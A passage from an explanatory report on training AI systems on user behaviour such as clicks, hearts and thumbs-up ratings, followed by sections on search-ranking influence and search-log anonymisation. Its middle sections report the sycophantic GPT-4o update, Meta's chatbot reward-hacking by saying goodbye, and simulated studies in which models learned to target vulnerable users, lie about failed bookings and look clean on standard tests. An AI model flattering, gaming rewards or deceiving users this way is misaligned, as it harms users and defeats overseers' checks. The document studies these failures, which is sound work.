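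A cap doesn't help if the things that raise the signal also lower the value. The reassuring result for light tails assumes that noise and value are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption. A lender's page might attract clicks because its title leaves out the interest rate. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, moreish content likewise raises visits while lowering value. The next three cases show this defect in real signals.

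### Twitter's engagement ranking

In early 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked people's timelines by predicting whether they would engage with each tweet, for example by replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted.

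The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each one expressed and aroused, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological scores.

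| Judgement | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Earlier trials at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, as it was built to do. However, it gave people only slightly more of what they said they wanted, and less of what they wanted among political posts. The posts it selected also contained more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

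The comparison with recent tweets matters because it holds constant whom people chose to follow. It can't show long-term effects, and participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. Some may also have given the answer that sounded respectable. Still, the overall result resembles the light-tailed case, in which value rises a little as the signal rises more. Politics looks like a subject where engagement and value diverge.

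Twitter's signal is fairly similar to a search click. Both are small actions people take during ordinary use, and both systems rank material that others wrote. But people reply to tweets to attack them, and they rarely open a search result for that reason. A searcher's query also limits what the engine can show. Someone who searches for a bus timetable won't get an angry argument, but someone who searches for a politician's name might.

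### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that when one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential.

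*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. An earlier statement, copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

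OpenAI chose the update much as the engine chose among 1,000 pages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions, narrowed them to a handful, and tried those on some users. People preferred one version's answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version was too eager to validate people. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the version because the users who had tried it liked it.

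OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company suspects that changes to the model's memory of past conversations also contributed to the problem. The case is good evidence that a system can get more user approval and still be worse, but weaker evidence about how much of the damage came from training on the ratings.

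A thumbs-up resembles a search click less than a reply to a tweet does, because people give it deliberately after reading the answer, whereas they click a search result before reading the page. A thumbs-up should therefore be better evidence than a click, so its failure suggests that clicks may fail too. A search engine can only choose among existing pages, but a chatbot can write whatever earns approval, including compliments to the user, which gives it far more room to exploit errors in the signal. A developer who moves click data from a ranking system to a language model loses the protection of that limit.

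### Meta's "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest measurements, because it compares otherwise identical systems trained with different amounts of the behavioural signal. The signal is a heart, which users of Meta's chatbot can give an answer by holding a finger on it. They do this for about one message in 1,000. The researchers chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

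A reward model was trained on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that real users gave.

The researchers then trained three chatbots on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on hearts, and tested each one on at least a million prompts from real users.

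| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, a small gain in absolute terms. The gain came mostly from a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases were in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

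The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developer wanted. People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned that pattern, and training against it taught the chatbot to say goodbye. In one conversation with the most heavily trained version, a user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Han and colleagues report no visible hacking at the lower weight, but the use of "bye" nearly tripled there too, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

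They also write that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, and describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages mean little on this scale because its zero point is arbitrary. Under the formula for raters' choices in the first section, a gap of 0.25 points implies that raters would prefer the baseline to the heavily trained version about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. The share of unsafe answers on a safety test rose from 11.4% to just under 13% in both versions.

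Like a click, a heart is a single tap made during ordinary use, and the researchers count its absence as a negative, as click models do with results that nobody opens. Hearts are rarer than clicks, though, and people give them after reading the answer. The goodbye problem would easily carry over to search logs. If a developer treats the last click of a session as the satisfying one, the system may learn to favour pages that end sessions, including pages that make people give up. In the gambling session, for example, it would learn to favour free spins.

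### Language models trained on clicks

No company appears to have published a general chatbot trained only on clicks on ordinary search results. Baidu has come closest. It places an answer written by a language model at the top of some results pages, and Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Real, the Better*, trained such a model on about 100,000 records of people viewing, clicking, liking or disliking the answers.

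They tried two methods. The first predicts people's behaviour and turns it into a numerical reward:

(likes − dislikes) / (views + clicks)

In the first method's score, clicks appear only in the divisor. Leaving aside a rescaling of the counts, an answer with 1,000 views, 20 likes and 5 dislikes scores 0.015, and adding 500 clicks would reduce that to 0.010. This is odd because the researchers list clicks as a positive sign. The second method describes users' behaviour in words, asks the model to write an answer that would produce it, and trains another model to detect whether the combination of query, answer and behaviour is genuine. This method uses clicks more directly because they are part of the description.

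The second method did about as well as ordinary training on raters' comparisons, according to Baidu's human assessors. When Jiang and colleagues added it to a model already trained that way, the new version won 19% of comparisons and lost 6%. GPT-4's judgments of the same kinds of comparison showed no significant improvement. The first method reduced the assessors' satisfaction scores. A later paper, *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), includes the second method in its design for an AI search system. These results don't show how much the clicks contributed, because the same training also used likes and dislikes.

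Comparisons between advertisements can avoid many of the confounding factors in search logs, where results differ in position as well as content. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a Meta model that rewrites advertisements. The researchers compared versions of an advertisement that had different text but the same image and audience, marked the version with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on these pairs. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model imitated well-written advertisements.

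The trial used clicks as both the training target and the measure of success, so it can't show whether the people who clicked were glad they did. The researchers call the click rate a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily, but even purchases would measure what advertisers want.

Other developers use clicks to train models that suggest what to search for next. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) describes these clicks as random, noisy and unbalanced, and trains a click predictor before adjusting the language model. *ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the phone maker OPPO, also adjusts for how often each person clicks. It gives extra weight to a click from someone who rarely clicks and to a suggestion ignored by someone who often does. The developers also give more weight to clicks on suggestions that make the phone do something, such as free up storage, because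 they believe users of a phone assistant really want this. The second adjustment is a judgement about users' goals that the developers added to the log, much like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable. The system increased clicks in trials on an assistant with over 150 million monthly users.

### Gains on independent measures

The best evidence for training on behaviour comes from conversations. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used 14,000 real conversations with chatbots and no ratings. Their method relies on what the user writes next. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets "Yes, water is wet", and complains that they wanted one word. The researchers show the model this complaint and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of the original answer. The training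 signal for each word is

log(probability given the complaint / probability without it)

If the complaint reduces the probability of the extra words from 50% to 5%, their signal is ln(0.1) ≈ −2.3, and training makes them less likely. The complaint doesn't change the probability of "Yes", so its signal is zero and training doesn't make it less likely.

The researchers then tested the models on standard benchmarks unrelated to those users. Qwen3-8B, an open model, improved on all five measures, including from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general answers and from 83.9 to 85.0 on following instructions. A smaller version gained 8.2 points on the general answers test but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding. Two other models improved on most tests, always by less than two points. These benchmarks measure the quality of answers and are weak evidence of whether people would endorse the results in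 their own lives. Kleine Buening and colleagues' only evidence on adapting a model to one person comes from simulated users.

Other results are mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the content of users' reactions helped a model with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used feedback to revise answers without further training. A large model's revisions were better when it didn't see the feedback, but with feedback, a larger share of the improvements concerned substance and not just style.

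Unlike a click, a complaint identifies what was wrong. The closest thing to a complaint in a search log is a reformulated query. Someone who types "jaguar" and then "jaguar top speed animal" has corrected the engine's first results in words. A developer who wants to repeat the success with conversations should probably start with such pairs and treat clicks as secondary.

### How well the remedies work

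Calibrating a behavioural signal with surveys helps only when some kinds of page have noisier signals than others. In the example with 1,000 pages, a survey would show that pages are worth half their signal on average. Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the engine would pick the same page. When the noise differs between kinds of page, calibration can change the order. If the noise has variance s², a page with signal U has an expected value of U/(1 + s²). A casino page with a signal of 5 and a noise variance of 4 is then worth 1, while a consumer guide with a signal of 2 and a variance of 0.25 is worth 1.6, so the guide should come first.

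In a simulation, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets according to what that person had said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Most of this problem disappeared when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. The simulation drew on few tweets, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them, so a live system might behave differently.

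Combining several signals reduces errors that the signals don't share. If the engine averages two measures with independent noise, the page it picks is worth about 2.6 instead of 2.3, and with four measures it is worth 2.9. But clicks, dwell time and return visits may all be high for a slot machine for the same reason, in which case averaging them wouldn't help. Meta's chatbots had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which didn't stop the goodbyes. Adding a signal at OpenAI made things worse because it diluted one that had been working. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores high on helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

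Limiting how far a system moves from its starting point has a more basic drawback, which is that it reduces value along with noise. An engine that chooses from 10 pages instead of 1,000 gets less noise in its choice, about 1.1 instead of 2.3, but the value falls by the same amount. A limit is still worthwhile if the signal becomes less accurate as the system moves into unfamiliar cases. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and others in which true performance began to fall once a model had moved too far. At Meta, Han and colleagues used a KL penalty as a limit and still got the goodbyes. Lowering the weight on hearts worked better.

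The GPT-4o update also raised return visits, which are an attractive delayed measure because people should come back to what serves them. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Unhappy people may use it more, but frequent use would still be a poor sign that someone is doing well. Regret would be a better measure, since measuring it means asking people to look back on what they chose. None of these companies reports training on it. A search engine could ask a small sample of users the next day whether they were glad they had opened a page, though many won't answer.

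Held-out human judgement comes from people whose opinions never enter the training. It has the best record of the five at detecting failures. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong before the release, and Meta's researchers found the repeated goodbyes by reading conversations. These judgements prevent nothing if the company ignores them, and OpenAI has since promised to let them block a release even when trials with users look good. Reading conversations is also slow, and Han and colleagues say it doesn't scale. If a developer tries fifty versions and releases the one the testers like best, the testers' opinions become another proxy, so a second group should judge that version.

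## Manipulation of the log and of the people in it

The argument for search logs also requires that interested parties do not distort the record, because even a developer who trains cautiously can learn the wrong thing from data that other people have tampered with. Outsiders distort the record when they create false entries or push their own pages up the results, and the search engine distorts it by shaping what people type and choose. A trained system could also change what people want, in which case the log would accurately record preferences that the system had produced.

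### Optimised pages, fake clicks and software that searches

Search engine optimisation is the work of making a page rank higher in the unpaid results. *The SEO effect*, a study of search results on controversial policy issues in Italy, distinguishes "white hat" techniques, which search engines accept, from "black hat" techniques, which they punish by removing a site until its owner fixes it. Even the accepted techniques affect the log, because optimised sites keep their positions for longer and users look through fewer pages of results than they once did. A casino that can afford good optimisation will therefore get clicks that an equally useful site without the budget won't. Those clicks come from real people, so a filter for fake traffic would leave them in.

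Click fraud means clicking without any interest in the page, usually to earn ad money, use up a competitor's ad budget or make a result look popular. Much of it relies on bots, programs that send queries or open pages automatically. Other bots have innocent purposes, such as checking where a company's website ranks, but they still add queries that don't reflect what any searcher cares about.

Outsiders can't measure what share of searches comes from machines. General estimates of bot traffic are a poor substitute because they usually count visits to websites, including visits by programs that never use a search engine. Google acknowledges that some automated queries get into Google Trends, which suggests its filters miss some of them.

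Filters typically look for behaviour that is rare in people, such as hundreds of queries a minute. Suppose that 300,000 of a million log entries are automated, and that a filter removes 95% of these and 1% of the human entries. This leaves 15,000 automated entries and 693,000 human ones, so only about 2% of the remaining log is fake. But fraud is concentrated where there is money to be made. If 5,000 of the remaining automated entries are clicks on casino pages for "free spins no deposit", and people made 10,000 real clicks for that query, a third of its clicks are fake. The fakes that remain are also the ones that look most human. The filter has also deleted 7,000 human entries, probably from people with unusual habits, such as someone who reloads a casino page all night.

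AI agents that search on people's behalf make it harder to decide what to filter from the log. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a quiet hotel near their mother's hospital. The agent sends twelve queries, opens nine pages within seconds and books a room. The entries aren't fraudulent, because a person wanted the hotel, but the agent chose the words and the clicks, and the dwell times show only how fast it reads. Discarding the entries removes a real intention from the log, but keeping them counts one person's wish twelve times and trains the next model partly on the behavior of an earlier one.

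### Rankings that change opinions

Even a log without bots would reflect the engine's own influence. People tend to click the top results, and *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) tested whether the order of results also changes what people think. Participants read a short introduction to political candidates, said whom they would vote for, then used a mock search engine and answered again. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw pages favouring a rival first.

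The research consisted of five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, according to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series. In the largest American experiment, more than 2,000 people chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew, and support for whichever candidate the ranking favoured rose by 37.1%. In India, 2,150 people chose among three candidates just before a real election, and support for the favoured candidate rose by 10.6%.

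These percentages are easy to misread. If 50 out of 100 people support a candidate before searching and 70 do afterwards, support has risen by 40%, but only 20 people in 100 have changed sides. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Zweig recalculates the Indian result as a share of all participants and finds that the rankings moved between 2% and 4% of them, depending on the candidate. She also traces the much-quoted claim that biased rankings can shift 20% or more of undecided voters to a figure of 19.8% from India. Epstein and Robertson reached it by leaving out people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, assuming that a search engine could identify such people and show them something else. Another figure, 80%, comes from one of many demographic groups they examined, and with enough groups, a very high result can appear by chance.

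Zweig's criticism is less convincing for the American experiment. She reports that 25% of the people who saw the ranking for candidate A moved towards A, and 13% of those who saw the ranking for B moved towards B. In the control group, which saw a balanced order, 6% moved towards A. Compared with that group, each ranking moved about 19 people in 100. She also objects to using the percentage increase to calculate how large a lead a search engine could overturn, but the calculation is right for two candidates who start level, because a move from 50–50 to 70–30 creates a lead of 40 points.

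In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the American experiment using the 2015 British election and tested warnings. Their three experiments had 3,600 participants in 39 countries.

| What participants saw | Rise in support for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| No warning | 39.0% |
| A banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured | 22.1% |
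| The banner, and a label on every result | 13.8% |

Only alternating between results for each candidate removed the effect completely.

The effect extends beyond elections. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports experiments with 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong views on their assigned topic. Biased rankings increased support for the favoured view by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. On artificial intelligence, supporters rose from 124 to 155 of 246 people, a net change of about 13 in 100.

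Epstein took part in all these studies, so independent replications are especially valuable, although the 2017 team also included David Lazer, a critic of Google Flu Trends. The experiments also exaggerate the bias of ordinary results. In the 2017 study, participants couldn't change the query, and the biased rankings ran from the pages most favourable to one candidate to those most favourable to the other. Participants gave their opinions immediately after searching, so the results don't show how long the change lasts. In an article for ProMarket, Epstein claims that Google has probably been deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections. The experiments show what a biased ranking could do, but they can't establish this claim because they don't show whether Google has used one.

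Autocomplete suggestions and answer boxes may have similar effects. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) argues that autocomplete suggestions can change opinions. If so, a suggestion affects the log twice, by supplying the words of one query and by influencing the searches that follow. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, researchers added a box with a direct answer above biased results. Support increased by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, but people with the box clicked 21% fewer results. The ranking and the box together influenced people at least as much as the ranking alone, while leaving less evidence in the log.

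### How a ranking confirms itself

These effects can reinforce one another when a search engine learns from its own log. Suppose two pages, A and B, are equally good, and the engine happens to put A first. Searchers look at the first position 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time, and they click 20% of the time on either page when they look at it. In 1,000 searches, A gets 180 clicks and B gets 120. A model trained on these raw clicks rates A one and a half times as good as B and keeps it first.

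The next 1,000 searches produce the same result. After twelve rounds, A has 2,160 clicks and B has 1,440, and the model's confidence has grown without any new information about the pages. Even if B were better, it would stay second unless more than 30% of the people who looked at it clicked.

Swapping the two pages at random for some users would expose this mistake, but it wouldn't help if the ranking had already changed people's minds. Suppose page A supports fracking, page B opposes it, and 1,000 undecided users start out evenly split. If seeing A first wins over 13 in 100 of them, as the biased rankings did in the experiment on artificial intelligence, 630 users now prefer A. A randomised test would correctly show that most users prefer A, and this would be good evidence for keeping the ranking that created the majority.

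### When changing the person pays

An engine that ranks pages by the next click can change people's opinions in this way by accident, but when a system is rewarded for what people do next month, changing their opinions can increase its reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement can therefore increase it by moving users towards those tastes.

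They demonstrated this with simulated users whose tastes gradually adapted to what they expected to see. They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over time. They then calculated how well the chosen items suited the users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
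|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. A company that recorded only engagement would have chosen it. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced engagement somewhat, and it still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices. However, they designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement, so it doesn't show how often real systems change tastes.

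Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem formally. Most training methods assume that a person judges outcomes by one fixed reward function. They let that function depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. A recommender that counts each click as it happens then roughly maximises

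R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

where R(θ₁, a₁) is how the person, in state of mind θ₁, rates the system's action a₁. (The full version also includes the situation before and after each action.) The system's first action can change θ₁, so it can influence the judge of everything it does next.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. After n theories, his ratings total 100 × (n − 2), which is positive from the third theory onwards. More generally, if a change lowers the reward by C once and then adds g at every later step, the gains make up for the loss after C/g steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. In those cases,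 a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the long-run average reward is higher afterwards.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait increases engagement today but reduces users' trust in the site later, so only a system that plans that far ahead has a reason to avoid it.

### Targeting the few who can be influenced

A system can benefit from changing only some people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky decision or answers to political questions. The main model had already had safety training and behaved well at the start, except in some conversations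 about risky decisions.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful choices, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to agree with extreme political views. In the emotional support conversations, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background details. It encouraged them in harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy maximises ratings because it gains approval from the 2% and loses none from the other 98%.

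Averages can easily hide such behaviour. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an inspector who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When another language model was used to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking.

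No real people took part, and the vulnerable users behaved as the researchers had instructed. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users would plausibly give such feedback. Paid raters give some protection against targeting because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A search history removes that protection because it can reveal a weakness that a system could learn to exploit, as when someone types "how to stop gambling" and then opens a casino page.

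### Manipulation or learning

Some changes in what people want are harmless. A music teacher may give a pupil a love of Bach, and a debt adviser may persuade a client to stop wanting a loan. As a working definition, manipulation changes what someone believes or wants by exploiting a weakness in their judgement, whereas learning does so through reasons or experience they can assess. A developer can't directly check which of these has happened, so researchers look for simpler tests.

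One test is whether the person would have endorsed the change beforehand. It correctly rules out what happened to Bob, but if he had started out believing the conspiracy theories, it would also have ruled out showing him the evidence that changed his mind. The test can also allow a change that ends badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Asking the person after the change is no safer, since Bob is glad that someone showed him the conspiracy theories once he believes them.

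Another test compares how a person changed with how they would have developed without the system. Researchers can estimate this with real people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, which suggests that some of their earlier polarisation came from the platform. But the course a person would have followed without the system may itself be bad. If someone's gambling is getting worse, an assistant that helps them stop changes their course more than one that does nothing.

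The third candidate is awareness, on the theory that people can resist an influence they notice. In experiments on rankings, noticing didn't always help. Epstein and Li report that in the large American experiment of 2015, the 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest. Epstein and colleagues found the same in 2017 when participants got no warning, but with a warning, noticing the bias reduced the effect. The people who noticed may have read the top results more carefully, so noticing didn't necessarily make them easier to persuade, but without a warning it didn't protect them. Harmless learning doesn't require awareness either, since children pick up their parents' language without noticing and nobody considers that manipulation.

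The difficulty extends beyond these three tests. Suppose someone hates their first run and rates it at −100, then comes to love running and rates every later run at +100. The numbers are the same as Bob's, yet most people would welcome this change. Carroll and colleagues also give one set of numbers different stories, and conclude that it may not be possible to tell from the numbers alone which changes are acceptable. They propose a cautious rule that allows a system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. The runner's numbers are the same, so the rule would forbid that change too.

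Kanwal and Tran think developers should accept that AI systems will influence people and set limits on how. They divide preferences into four layers (momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values) and propose five constraints on a system that tries to improve someone's life.

| Constraint | What it requires of the system |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Not to create lasting conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values |
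| Reflective endorsement | To leave the person with little regret when they look back |
| Bounded influence | To limit how much and how fast it changes their preferences, compared with a chosen baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Not to increase the factual errors on which their preferences depend |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | To keep more options open when it is less sure what they want |

The combination is stronger than any of its parts. Bob the believer has no regrets, so his case would pass the test of reflective endorsement, but a change that large and sudden would probably exceed the limit on influence. Epistemic integrity comes closest to separating manipulation from learning, because it considers how a preference came about. It would rule out a casino offer that misled people about the odds, but it helps less with a biased ranking, which can persuade people with accurate pages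 by putting one side first.

No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and Kanwal and Tran leave the most important quantities open, including how much influence to allow and what baseline to use. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for educational software, and they accept that a baseline without intervention fails for addiction, where a person may need help to change course. The system would also have to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, language and feedback. A search company that relied on its own log for this would be measuring its influence with data it had already influenced. It would do better to ask people about their goals before and after some months of use, and to compare them with a randomly chosen group using a version without the trained ranking.

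## Re-identification, anonymisation and what is lost

A year of one person's searches would help a developer tell the worried sister from a gambler, but it would also help a stranger identify that person. Anyone who trains on search logs therefore needs to protect people's privacy while keeping the data useful. Companies and regulators have tried several methods since 2006, but most of these remove the links between searches that make a log informative about values.

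### The AOL release

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of its users' searches for researchers to study. The release contained about 20 million queries from around 650,000 users (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026, *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*). Counting every row in the files, including requests for a second page of results, gives 36 million. AOL replaced each account name with a number, but used the same number for all of that person's searches, so anyone could group together all of a person's searches in the release.

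User 4417749 had searched for "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in a nearby subdivision. Two New York Times reporters followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She told them that she often looked up illnesses for her friends. A reader of the log would probably have wrongly assumed that the symptoms were her own.

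AOL apologised and took the files down within days, but others had already copied them, and the copies still circulate. The company dismissed two employees, its chief technology officer resigned, and some users sued.

### Why a chain of searches identifies someone

No single search would have identified Arnold. Thousands of people lived in Lilburn, and people all over the country have numb fingers. But each additional search ruled out most of the people who fit the earlier ones.

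Suppose a region has 500,000 inhabitants, and a search log contains three clues about one of them, each of which fits one person in 100. The first clue leaves 5,000 candidates and the second leaves 50. The third would leave 0.5 on average, so anyone who fits all three is quite likely to be the searcher. Real clues overlap, since someone who looks up retirement homes is also more likely to look up arthritis, so an investigator may need a few more clues, which a frequent searcher supplies within weeks.

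Exact times can also connect a person to a log. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* gives the example of Netflix, which released film ratings without names. Researchers identified some customers by matching the dates of their ratings with public reviews on the film website IMDb. Someone who holds another timestamped record of a person's searches, such as an employer's network log, could match it to a search log in the same way.

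### k-anonymity and free text

*Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes k-anonymity as the first formal model of privacy. The publisher removes direct identifiers, such as names, and then looks for details that identify people only in combination. Postcode, birth date and sex, for example, together single out 87% of Americans. At least k records must share each combination that remains in the data, so an attacker who knows a person's details has at most a one in k chance of picking the right record.

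This works well for a table with a few fixed columns. In a search log, the query is itself a column, and people can put anything in it. Someone might type "losing my dental licence over gambling". Even if the publisher has made sure that 1,000 people share the searcher's region, device and language, readers will have a good idea of who typed it if the local newspaper reported one dentist's disciplinary hearing that week. They could still be wrong, since the dentist's wife might have typed it.

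The publisher can close this gap by applying the rule to the text as well, so that at least k people must have typed the same words. That removes most of the variety in the log. According to PPC Land, 80% to 90% of the distinct queries Google receives over 13 months are each typed by only one user. Even the weakest rule, with k set at 2, would delete or alter all of them.

k-anonymity also doesn't prevent every disclosure. If 30 people share a set of details and all 30 searched for bankruptcy lawyers, an observer who knows that a neighbour is among them has learned something about the neighbour without finding the right record.

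### Publishing counts with noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person from published data, whatever else they already know. It compares what a publisher might release from a log that includes the person with what it might release from the same log without them. For every set of possible outputs,

P(output, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(output, without the person) + δ

and the same must hold with the two logs exchanged. A smaller ε means better protection. When ε is 1, one person's whole search history can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance, δ.

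In *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, published in 2009, Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues showed how to release part of a search log under this rule. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep at most d queries from each user.
2. Count how often each query occurs, and add random noise to the count.
3. Publish only the queries whose noisy count exceeds a threshold K.
4. Publish a count for each of these queries, with fresh noise, and noisy counts of the clicks on its results.

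The cap prevents one very active user from having a large influence. The noise conceals whether any particular person contributed to a count, and the threshold keeps out queries that only one person typed. For the choice of queries, the noise has a scale of d/ε and the threshold is

K = d × (1 − ln(2δ/d)/ε)

With a cap of 20 queries per user, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise has a scale of 20 and the threshold is about 342. The threshold is this high because one person might have typed the same query 20 times, and the noise must almost never push such a query above it. The table applies these settings to an invented log of 100,000 distinct queries.

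| Times each query occurs | Distinct queries | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 |

Only 0.5% of distinct queries remain, but they account for 68% of all searches. Publishing the counts and clicks adds to ε, so the complete release protects people somewhat less than these settings suggest.

A developer could lower the cap to one query per user, which would reduce the threshold to about 14, but the log would then contain only one search from each person. No setting preserves the queries that only one person typed. If the algorithm published them often, it would reveal that person's presence in the log, which differential privacy is meant to prevent.

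### Google's method and the Commission's

Google's dataset, which it began to offer to rival search engines in Europe in 2024, used thresholds without noise. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. It gave figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users had viewed it in the same country, on the same kind of device, during the quarter. PPC Land reports that the two rules removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and 30% to 40% of total query volume. One company bought a licence and took only a small sample.

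The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 replaces this method. Google must now apply four steps to each day's searches:

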